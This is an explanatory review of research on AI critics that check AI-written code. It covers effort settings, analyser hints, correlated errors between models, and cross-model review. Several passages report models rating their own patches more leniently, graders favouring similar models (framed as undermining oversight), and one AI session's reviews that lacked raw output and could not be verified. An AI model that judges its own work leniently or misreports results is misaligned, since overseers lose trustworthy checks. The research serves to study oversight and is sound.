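In *Beyond Blind Spots*, IBM researchers Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) studied critics that IBM already used to assess AI-written COBOL, an old programming language that many businesses still rely on. They had a model write 100 programs containing realistic errors, and experts studied which errors two of the critics missed. The critics had particular trouble with missing code, such as a check that a file had opened properly, and with problems spread over several lines. The researchers then wrote an analytic checker that looks for more than 30 of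 these error types and produces a short message about each error it finds.

On 100 new programs with planted errors, four critics working alone found about 45% to 63% of the errors. When the researchers added the checker's messages to the prompt as hints, the critics found 48% to 74.1%, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. Most of the gain came from errors that the checker found and the critics had missed.

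These percentages need care, because nobody counted all the errors in the programs. Fandina and colleagues estimated the total by combining the errors the checker found with those the unaided critic found. This leaves out any error that both missed, so the true shares are probably lower. The hinted critics also received a list of many of the errors they were then scored on. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem with generators that receive an analyser's warnings, where scoring the code with the same analyser overstates the benefit.

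The hints also seem to have narrowed what the critics looked for. With hints, they found only 45% to 70% of the problems they had reported without hints. Some of this difference could be ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers don't report how many findings a critic repeats when run twice without hints. A team could avoid the risk by running the critic both with and without hints and merging the findings, at about twice the cost.

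Hints can also mislead a critic. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions to check for security flaws, along with true or invented notes from an analyser. True notes barely improved accuracy. Notes that falsely claimed a safety check was present cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models looked for the check and found it.

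Prompting the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Having a model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. So for a team that passes analyser results to a critic, the assurances are a bigger concern than the warnings.

Critics can also sort real bugs from false alarms among a static analyser's warnings. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method judged warnings at a company with 93% to 94% accuracy. This approach can't reveal bugs that the analyser never flagged.

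Dismissing a warning is also harder to justify than confirming one, because one failing run is enough to prove a bug, while a dismissal is only right if no possible run would fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested language models on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. Every model dismissed some of the real bugs when it made the final decision. When the models only gathered the relevant code for a more precise analyser, the combination removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and kept all 40 bugs.

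### How much effort to pay for

Many recent models have an effort setting, which controls how much they think, how many commands they run and how much they write before answering. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how this setting affects a critic that acts as a gate in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system for running AI coding agents that includes such a gate, and Zhang is also a member of the Trust My Bot organisation.

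They used 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. A stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, showed that some were wrong. After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

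Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Each critic got the issue text and the whole repository, and could run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't see the scoring tests. It had to pass or fail the patch, and could fail it only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and methods for Opus before its main reviews began, but didn't do so for Sonnet and Haiku, so the results for those two models are exploratory.

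| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 of 55 (.67) | 2 of 35 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (.47) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (.45) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (.65) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (.60) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (.49) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (.78) | 2 | $0.002 |
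| Haiku, medium | 35 (.64) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (.51) | 4 | $0.008 |

*Results from Shen and colleagues. Costs cover use of the model at list prices.*

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. The difference was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku but narrowly missed the study's threshold for Sonnet. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 patches without any recorded thinking, and 6 of those 18 were wrong.

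Whether high effort is worth its price depends on the model. Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches, at about $0.41 per extra catch. Raising it from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. Running Opus at medium effort cost about 20% less than at high, but the researchers had decided in advance that a worthwhile saving would be 30%. Medium effort saved 39% with Sonnet and 51% with Haiku, but the researchers couldn't show that it was about as accurate as high effort.

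Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches and Opus at medium effort rejected 29, but Haiku cost about 8% as much. Haiku also rejected four correct patches, while Opus rejected two. The study's 90 patches are too few to determine whether the two are equally good.

None of these settings makes the critic a strong filter for wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of accepted patches would be correct if a team accepted them all, and 91% if it accepted only those Opus approved at medium effort. The critics rarely rejected correct patches, but even a low rate adds up for a team with hundreds of pull requests a month.

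The biggest caveat is that, for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, it is doubtful whether the reported issue called for the missing behaviour. The stricter tests come from the official fix, so they can check for behaviour that the issue never mentions, and a critic with only the issue to go by could reasonably accept a patch without it. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of these 32 patches, but only one of the six where the issue clearly required the tested behaviour.

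If the 32 are left out, every model still accepts fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but the differences no longer pass the study's tests. The evidence is also too weak to show that medium effort matches high for Opus. The sorting is uncertain because Opus 5.5 did it after the results were in, and no human checked it.

The figures also understate what a human reviewer could get from these critics. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the critic described the tested defect in its comments but passed the patch anyway. Counting those reviews, Opus mentioned the defect for 23 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and 36 at high effort. An automatic gate uses only the verdict, but a person could act on the comments. Claude models also judged which comments described the defect, again without a human check.

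Opus also seems to have seen many of the official fixes in training. From the issue text alone, it reproduced about two thirds of the fixes' new lines. This didn't make it a better critic. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches whose official fix it could fully reproduce, and 31% of those whose fix it could reproduce only in part. It may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, or those issues may have been harder. Either way, the rates could differ on private code, and the study covers only one project.

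Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computing their critic could use and tested it on problems that an earlier critic had found and people had confirmed. Even a small budget recovered a large share of the serious problems, and extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. In the Django study, extra effort caught more wrong patches but hardly changed false alarms. The choice of problems may explain much of this difference, since OpenAI's test left out anything that the earlier critic had missed. OpenAI also found that cutting the budget hurt the critic more on AI-written code than on human-written code, so a team whose pull requests come mostly from AI has more reason to use the extra effort.

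## Whether the critic shares the generator's blind spots

Whoever sets up a critic also has to choose which model it runs on. The convenient choice is the model that wrote the code. But if that model didn't know how bond markets estimate interest rates when it wrote a function, it probably won't know when it reviews the function either. An obvious remedy is to have another model do the review, but people who recommend this often run together four different arrangements:

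- A model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has the request, its own reasoning and its own answer in front of it.
- The same model in a fresh session sees the code as if it came from a stranger, but it has the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge.
- A different model has different gaps, at least in part.
- A more capable model has fewer gaps, whether or not they overlap with the generator's.

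Suppose a programmer stops asking Claude to check its own work in a long chat and instead pastes the code into a newer model from OpenAI. She has changed the conversation, the model and perhaps the reviewer's capability at once. If the reviews improve, she can't tell which change was responsible.

### The share of defects that both miss

Take two critics that read the same code. One misses a share p of the defects and the other misses a share q. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both critics miss a share pq. Usually the misses are related, and the correlation r measures how closely. It is 0 when a miss by one critic tells us nothing about the other, and 1 when the two always miss the same defects. The share that both miss is

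pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If each critic scores 1 for a defect it misses and 0 for one it finds, the average product of the two critics' scores is the share of defects that both miss. The correlation is that share minus pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)).

If each critic misses 40% of the defects, pq is 0.16 and the square root is 0.24:

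| Correlation r | Share that both miss | Share of the first critic's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0% |

If the generator takes the place of the first critic, p is the share of possible mistakes that it fails to avoid. Every defect in its finished code is one of those mistakes, so the last column gives the critic's recall on that code. A critic that finds 60% of bugs in general would find only 30% of this generator's bugs if r were 0.5. Testing the critic on bugs from other sources wouldn't reveal the drop.

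A more capable critic has a lower miss rate, q, which can offset considerable correlation between the critics' misses. Suppose a team replaces the second critic with one that misses only 20% of defects, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the first critic's. Together the two miss 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.196, or about 16% of defects, the same as with the weaker critic at zero correlation.

Zietsman argues that r is high when the critic and the generator come from the same model family. He concedes that none of the studies he cites measured shared misses in a simple setup where one model writes and another reviews.

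A positive r can also arise because some bugs are harder than others for everyone, including people, which makes two critics' misses overlap even if their training differs. Changing the model helps only with the overlap that comes from similar training. Catching a bug that is simply hard may take a stronger critic or a test.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from outside. The models often corrected the outside error but left their own alone. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models also used many more words that signal a correction, such as "But" or "However", when responding to outside errors. Inserting one of these words after a model's own error made the model more likely to fix it, so at least some of the time the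 model had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it.

For code review, the most direct evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models write patches for real software issues and then rate how correct the patches were. They kept each patch the same but changed where it appeared. In the neutral version, it appeared in a fresh conversation as if the user had supplied it. In another, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and in a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

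The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails. A perfect critic scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in the neutral version, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier message, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for wrong patches, which are the ones a critic needs to catch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the score was 0.99 in every layout.

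Telling the model that it had written the patch hardly mattered. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. The bias seems to come from where the patch appears in the conversation. A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably reduce it. In one test, on unsafe code that a planted instruction had led the model to write, the bias made approval five times as likely.

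Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges with one patch each, so the size of the effect in a long working session is unknown. Giving the critic the code in a new conversation is an easy way to avoid the problem. But if a team tests its critic on stored examples and then asks the generator to check its own work in the same chat, the reviews will be worse than they were in the test.

It is less clear whether a fresh session also helps a critic find more defects. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each. Claude reviewed the work once in the session that had produced it, twice in that session, or in a fresh session with only the work. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either one is low.

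The fresh session scored 28.6% and the second review in the old session 21.7%, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the old session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to tell them apart. The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for fresh sessions based on one run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. It scored only 25.0% and 23.7% in later runs, and Song withdrew the claim.

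Song may have found so little bias where Khullar and colleagues found a clear one because Song's errors were added in separate sessions, after Claude had written the work. When Claude reviewed the work in the original conversation, it was looking for mistakes it hadn't made there, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias mostly disappears when the work isn't the model's own.

A fresh session also doesn't remove self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own writing higher than other writing. Earlier work that Khullar and colleagues cite traces this partly to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is still predictable to it in a new session.

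### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the critic should help most when it makes different mistakes from the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models' mistakes differ, using answers from more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

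When two models both got a question wrong on the smaller leaderboard, HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On the larger leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Nearly every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

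Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. If a team picks two of the best models from rival companies, they may therefore share more errors than the team expects.

These percentages describe what happens once both models are wrong, so they are not values of r, because the formula requires how often both are wrong. They still matter to a person reading a review. If the critic and the generator make the same mistake, the critic approves the work and nobody gets a warning, whereas if their mistakes differ, the critic will at least object to something, and the person may look into it.

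Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers. Each marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This overstatement was often larger for models from the marker's own company. The markers also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

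Some of the agreement between models comes from faulty questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered over 12,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro test. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Faulty questions can therefore inflate the figures, but seven are far too few to explain the general pattern.

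Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on most questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement makes strong models look alike. The correction is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

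Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. By chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they match on 84%, the result is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In this simple version, with equally accurate models, the result equals the r in the formula for joint misses. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

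They used this measure to compare 130 models, matching each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made the models' mistakes only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The researchers also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The largest of the three Qwen markers judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Using a marker other than the generator therefore doesn't remove self-preference, because a different model may still favour models similar to it.

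*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some confident errors on 46 hard science questions. The sample was too small for the overlap to be statistically significant, but all four models in the comparison got the same six questions wrong.

All of this evidence comes from exam questions, and code can be wrong in many more ways than a question with three or nine wrong answers. The limited evidence on code is mixed. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) collected 86,726 errors that stopped AI-written programs from compiling or running, and found that the patterns differed substantially across seven models. That suggests a second model may have somewhat different blind spots. But these errors show up when someone runs the program, and the analysis left out programs that run and give the wrong result, which would include most latent bugs.

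In Zietsman's small panel of critics, OpenAI's Codex and Claude both missed one of those quieter errors, the swapped fuel reserves, in every run, so using one to check the other would not have helped with that bug. But critics built on models from the same company can also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a bug in a function that checks ship identification numbers in all five runs, while Amazon Q, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught it in none. The company that made a model is therefore only a rough guide to which bugs it will miss.

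### Claude and GPT reviewing each other's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. All the problems were published after the models' training data ended. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, seeing only the problem and the draft, with no way to run the code. The researchers used hidden tests to determine whether each program was correct.

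| Code written by | Reviewed by | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

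*Results from Xiang and colleagues.*

Both gains for GPT-5.5's drafts were statistically significant, and so was the loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's.

Independence does not seem to be the main benefit of adding a second model. GPT-5.5's misses differ from Claude's exactly as much as Claude's differ from GPT-5.5's, so independence should have helped in both directions, but one pairing gained 21 programs overall and the other lost 10. The models' difference in ability may explain this better, since Claude solved 106 of the problems alone and GPT-5.5 solved 83. Earlier work that Xiang and colleagues cite also found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's drafts.

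The row in which GPT-5.5 reviewed itself supports the same reading. It fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so it could solve most of the problems it had got wrong when given another try. Claude, a different and stronger critic, fixed only five more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one.

Claude may not have been reviewing in the ordinary sense, because the prompt asked the critic to return a finished program, either the original or an improved one. A critic could ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. If Claude had done that every time, about 91% of the programs should have passed, close to the 89.7% that passed when it was given GPT-5.5's drafts. The experiment has no control in which a model just writes a second answer, so some fixes may not have depended on the draft or on any comment about it. In at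 least one case, Claude repaired no bug and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the program from loading.

GPT-5.5's 13 regressions also depend on this design. In one, it threw out a working method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers and wrote a new one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to start again when unsure, while Claude tends to make small repairs. They didn't measure this, and their own list of cases records the small repair they credit to Claude as one GPT-5.5 made to its own code. They also suggest that Claude checks more of its work before answering, which fits the 86 seconds it took per task, against GPT-5.5's 39.

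*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* documents a tendency to find fault with correct code. This tendency probably does more damage in this setup than in a human review, where a person can dismiss a critic's false alarm about a working program. Here the critic's changes went straight into the program. If the critic had only written comments, the 13 broken programs might instead have been 13 false alarms that wasted a person's time, though some would still have led the person to make a bad change. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the 26 fixes a person would have accepted and carried out from a comment.

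In the experiment, Claude working alone passed two more tasks than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its critic, and it cost $0.23 per task instead of $0.44. No setup with a critic beat Claude alone. For a team that wants correct programs at the lowest price, a critic was worth its cost only when GPT-5.5 had to write the draft. In that case, having GPT-5.5 review its own work was cheaper, at about $0.95 for each net program gained, compared with $1.40 when Claude was the critic.

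The results cover one pair of models and small, self-contained puzzles that a strong model can consider as a whole. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two mixed pairings directly. On a pull request in a large program, a critic is less likely to solve the task from scratch, so using a different model as the critic might matter more.

### Two reviews by one model or one review by each

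*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) kept the critics in an advisory role. It reused the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from the earlier experiment, along with Claude's reviews of that work, and added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. A program matched each critic's findings to the planted errors by location and wording.

In a fresh session with only the work to go on, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, including 35 (41%) that both found, and both missed the other 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would both have missed about 54 errors. The actual 65 corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.31. Part of that correlation must come from some errors being harder for any critic to find, since every critic in the experiment did poorly on errors that involved how the work would be used.

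Two reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models. Pairs of fresh-session reviews by Claude shared about 52% of the errors that either one found, and pairs by GPT-5.4 shared about 59%, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared about 46% on average. The 41% above comes from a single pair of runs, with GPT-5.4 working from the same limited prompt as Claude. A second review by a different model therefore found somewhat more new errors, but even the same model found quite different errors from one run to the next.

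The comparison of most use to a team with money for two reviews is this one:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

*Errors found by at least one of the two reviews, from Song. The last row leaves out one piece of work because a review of it failed.*

The mixed pair beat two Claude reviews by a statistically significant margin. It found 82 of the 145 errors, compared with 76 for two GPT-5.4 reviews, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Song concludes that the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one. Xiang and colleagues had the same difficulty.

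Using a different model as the critic didn't help when that model was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest critic, had an F1 of 24.0% when it also saw the original request, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. On the ten pieces of code, Claude scored 40.7%, higher than every critic from another company, the best of which scored 37.2%. The other critics' advantage was in the tutorials, so the headline figure may not apply to code, although Song didn't test the differences between categories.

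Another company's critic can also raise kinds of false alarms that the generator's own model wouldn't. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini critics came from gaps in the critic's knowledge. Most often, these were claims that a feature or tool didn't exist.

Song audited the data before publishing, and the audit weakens the comparison. The reviews by GPT and Gemini have timestamps and model identifiers, but Claude's 360 reviews have no raw output behind them because another Claude session copied them into result files. In one run where Claude reviewed its work in the original session, 92% of the finding descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody can confirm that they came from real reviews. Song dropped that run and calls the rest of Claude's reviews, including the fresh-session reviews in the table, "unverified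 rather than known to be clean".

Song discloses other weaknesses in the scores. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it can credit a finding for pointing at the right line without naming the right error. The answer key is in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews in the first run are in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's hits. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read files, and Song has no record of which folder it could see, though none of its findings mentions the answer key. Claude's results also varied widely, with 56 errors found in one run and 37 and 29 in the others. Over all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so the table shows the highest result for each.

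According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors, a limitation that better record-keeping wouldn't remove. Claude may recognise errors it invented on purpose more easily than natural mistakes, which it failed to notice while writing. If so, the experiment overstates how well Claude criticises its own work and understates what another model would add in practice. Neither of Song's papers tests a critic on defects that come from the generator's real blind spots.

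The benefit of combining critics also depends on how a team merges their findings. If a finding counts when either critic reports it, the team gets the benefit shown in Song's table, along with both critics' false alarms. If a finding counts only when both report it, the team keeps the 35 errors that both caught and loses the 50 that only one caught. Zietsman cites work on groups of models that vote on programs, in which voting tends to select the most common wrong answer over a correct one that few models gave.

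Changing the critic also doesn't remove the need for tests or a written requirement. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that models correct themselves well on tasks with reliable outside feedback, such as a tool's output.

### AI critics on AI-written pull requests

Developers already run these combinations on public code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched events from January 2024 to April 2026 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They identified AI authors and critics by the marks these tools leave, such as a standard line in the description or an account that the tool's maker controls. They found 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI critic.

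Most of those reviews came from the product that had written the code:

| Reviewed by | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| the same product | 208,145 |
| a different product | 45,269 |
| both (also counted above) | 4,773 |

AI review of AI-written pull requests grew quickly, from about a hundred pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to over 80,000 in the third. People seem to pair the tools based on what each product offers. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot-written pull requests that had an AI review, while other products reviewed nearly all of those written by Claude Code and Cursor.

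The 8.8% is uncertain. In Duma and colleagues' smaller sample, about 35% of AI-written pull requests had an AI review. The two studies selected projects and recognised AI tools differently. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb excluded 38% of their candidate pull requests, nearly all because the only evidence of an AI author was the branch name, which a person can choose freely. They treat their counts as minimums and their percentages as true only of the activity they could identify.

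Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, on code from their own product. A small number of heavily commented pull requests accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI's Codex showed almost no difference. Comment counts can show whether a critic is lenient toward its own product's code only if the pull requests contain similar numbers of defects, and the researchers didn't match them by size, language or project.

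The same problem affects what critics comment on. CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Claude Code may write code that needs more restructuring, or people may give it larger jobs. CodeRabbit also assigned these labels itself, and nobody checked them.

The data can't show whether critics share the generator's blind spots, because they identify products but not models. Two products can run on the same model, and one product can run on several. Nobody knows which defects the pull requests contained, so nobody can count what a critic missed. The researchers collected only AI reviews, so a person may also have reviewed any of the pull requests. The researchers instead propose an experiment that plants known defects in realistic pull requests and compares critics that run on the generator's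 model, a related model and an unrelated one.

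## Limiting false alarms and nitpicks

A longer prompt, a larger budget or a second critic can each produce more findings, which a person then has to check. Some will be false alarms or nitpicks, which take time away from the real defects. Whoever builds or installs a critic therefore has to decide how much it should report.

### Why a critic that reports more is wrong more often

A critic has better grounds for some findings than for others. Suppose it notices six possible problems in a pull request, with chances of being real of 90%, 80%, 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it reports the top three, about 2.3 of them will be real on average, a precision of 77%. If it reports all six, about 2.9 will be real, and precision falls to 48%.

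A team can make a critic report more or fewer possible problems by changing its instructions. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and each step toward sharing more raised recall but lowered precision. To improve both at once, the critic has to rank more of the real problems near the top of its possible findings, as OpenAI's critic did once it could read the whole repository and run code.

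CriticGPT's review of the `/safedir` function identified the real flaw, the `startswith` check, but also raised lesser issues. It objected that the function opens files only for reading, though nobody had asked for a function that writes, and warned that printing an error message could expose the program's inner workings. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstated the other issues. Across models, those that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones.

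### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to choose a point on this trade-off without training a new critic each time. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, has the critic write many draft critiques and picks one using the reward model from the critic's training.

It relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a quotation from the code. The search works like this:

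1. It adds the mark that opens a quotation to the start of an empty critique. The critic now has to quote some passage and comment on it, even if it would have preferred to stop. It writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four drafts, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the ending of each kept draft, including any last paragraph that quotes nothing, and opens another quotation. The critic writes four continuations of each draft, making eight new drafts.
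4. The search again keeps the best two and repeats the process until it has run four rounds.
5. It chooses the final critique from all the drafts of every round, by the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

The first round produces 4 drafts and the other three produce 8 each, so there are 28 candidates. A short draft from the first round can still win if the later comments lower the longer drafts' scores too much.

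The bonus controls how long the winning critique is. Suppose one draft has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and a longer one has four comments and a score of 0.7, because the two added comments lower its score. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short draft wins 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the long draft wins 1.5 to 1.4. A higher bonus therefore lets in comments that lower the reward score, which raises recall and lowers precision.

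McAleese and colleagues used four settings of the bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five comments. Unless they state otherwise, their CriticGPT results use the four-comment setting. They also ran the search with ordinary ChatGPT, whose critiques then averaged four to seven comments. These critiques covered more problems than ChatGPT's usual ones, but no setting made them very precise. The search can only choose among the drafts a model writes, so it doesn't make up for a weaker critic.

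Every comment earns the same bonus, whether it describes a security flaw or a missing space. Only the reward score distinguishes them, and it predicts what contractors would prefer, so the search might select a convincing false alarm. Even with the search, McAleese and colleagues call the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "still quite high".

The reward score can also be used to decide which critiques people should look at first. When the answers with the highest-scoring critiques were at the front of the queue, raters were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones. A team with limited time for checking could order its pull requests the same way.

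### False alarms when most code is correct

The share of a critic's warnings that are false also depends on how often the code is wrong. In the Django study by Shen and colleagues, three Claude 5.5 models passed or failed patches at three levels of effort. Across all nine combinations, the critics rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41.4%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (8.6%), so they were nearly five times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one.

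At the researchers' estimate that about one patch in six is wrong, 1,000 patches would include 167 wrong ones. The rest is arithmetic from their totals, not a result they report:

- Of the 167 wrong patches, the critic rejects 41.4%, or about 69.
- Of the 833 correct patches, it rejects 8.6%, or about 71.
- It accepts the other 860, of which 98 are wrong.

Of the 140 rejected patches, 71 are good, so about half of the rejections are false. The share of wrong patches among those accepted falls from 16.7% to about 11.4%, but someone has to look into all 140 rejections, or the 71 good patches are lost.

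The same critic would do much better or worse on other code:

| Wrong patches per 1,000 | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 81 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 167 | 69 | 71 | 49% | 11.4% |
| 500 | 207 | 43 | 83% | 39.1% |

*Arithmetic from the pooled rates of Shen and colleagues, assuming that the rates stay the same.*

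Many tests of critics use equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, as in the last row. If a team sees that 83% of rejections were right in such a test, it will get far more false alarms than it expects when it uses the critic on code that is usually correct. The proportion of rejections that are false alarms will grow as the generator improves, unless the critic improves too.

The pooled rates are rough because they mix cheap and expensive settings, and many of the patches counted as wrong may not have been wrong. A critic might also correctly reject a patch but give a mistaken reason, leaving the reviewer to find the bug.

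### When a finding is worth reporting

A critic that is right only half the time, or even a fifth of the time, can be well worth having if checking is cheap and the bugs are expensive. A simple rule is to report a finding when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the finding is real, L is the loss avoided by fixing the problem now, and c is the cost of checking the finding. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check a finding and the bug would later cost 5 hours, the finding is worth reporting whenever it has more than about a 3% chance of being real.

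Trębacz and colleagues use a fuller version, which adds the damage that a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it. If F is that damage, the critic should report a finding when

p × L − c − (1 − p) × F > 0

If a false alarm in the example wastes another 30 minutes, perhaps because someone starts to fix code that works, the threshold rises to about 12%.

The rule also explains why a critic should leave out nitpicks. The critic may be certain that a typo is real, but if the typo harms nobody, L is close to zero and even a tiny c outweighs it. OpenAI's example is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. Because L varies so much, a critic should not use a single probability threshold for all findings. It should mention a possible security flaw at a much lower probability than a naming suggestion.

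In practice, nobody knows these quantities well. The critic has to estimate p for its own findings, and L depends on what the code is for, which the critic may not know. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance by writing instructions for all or part of a project, so people who know the code can supply some of that information.

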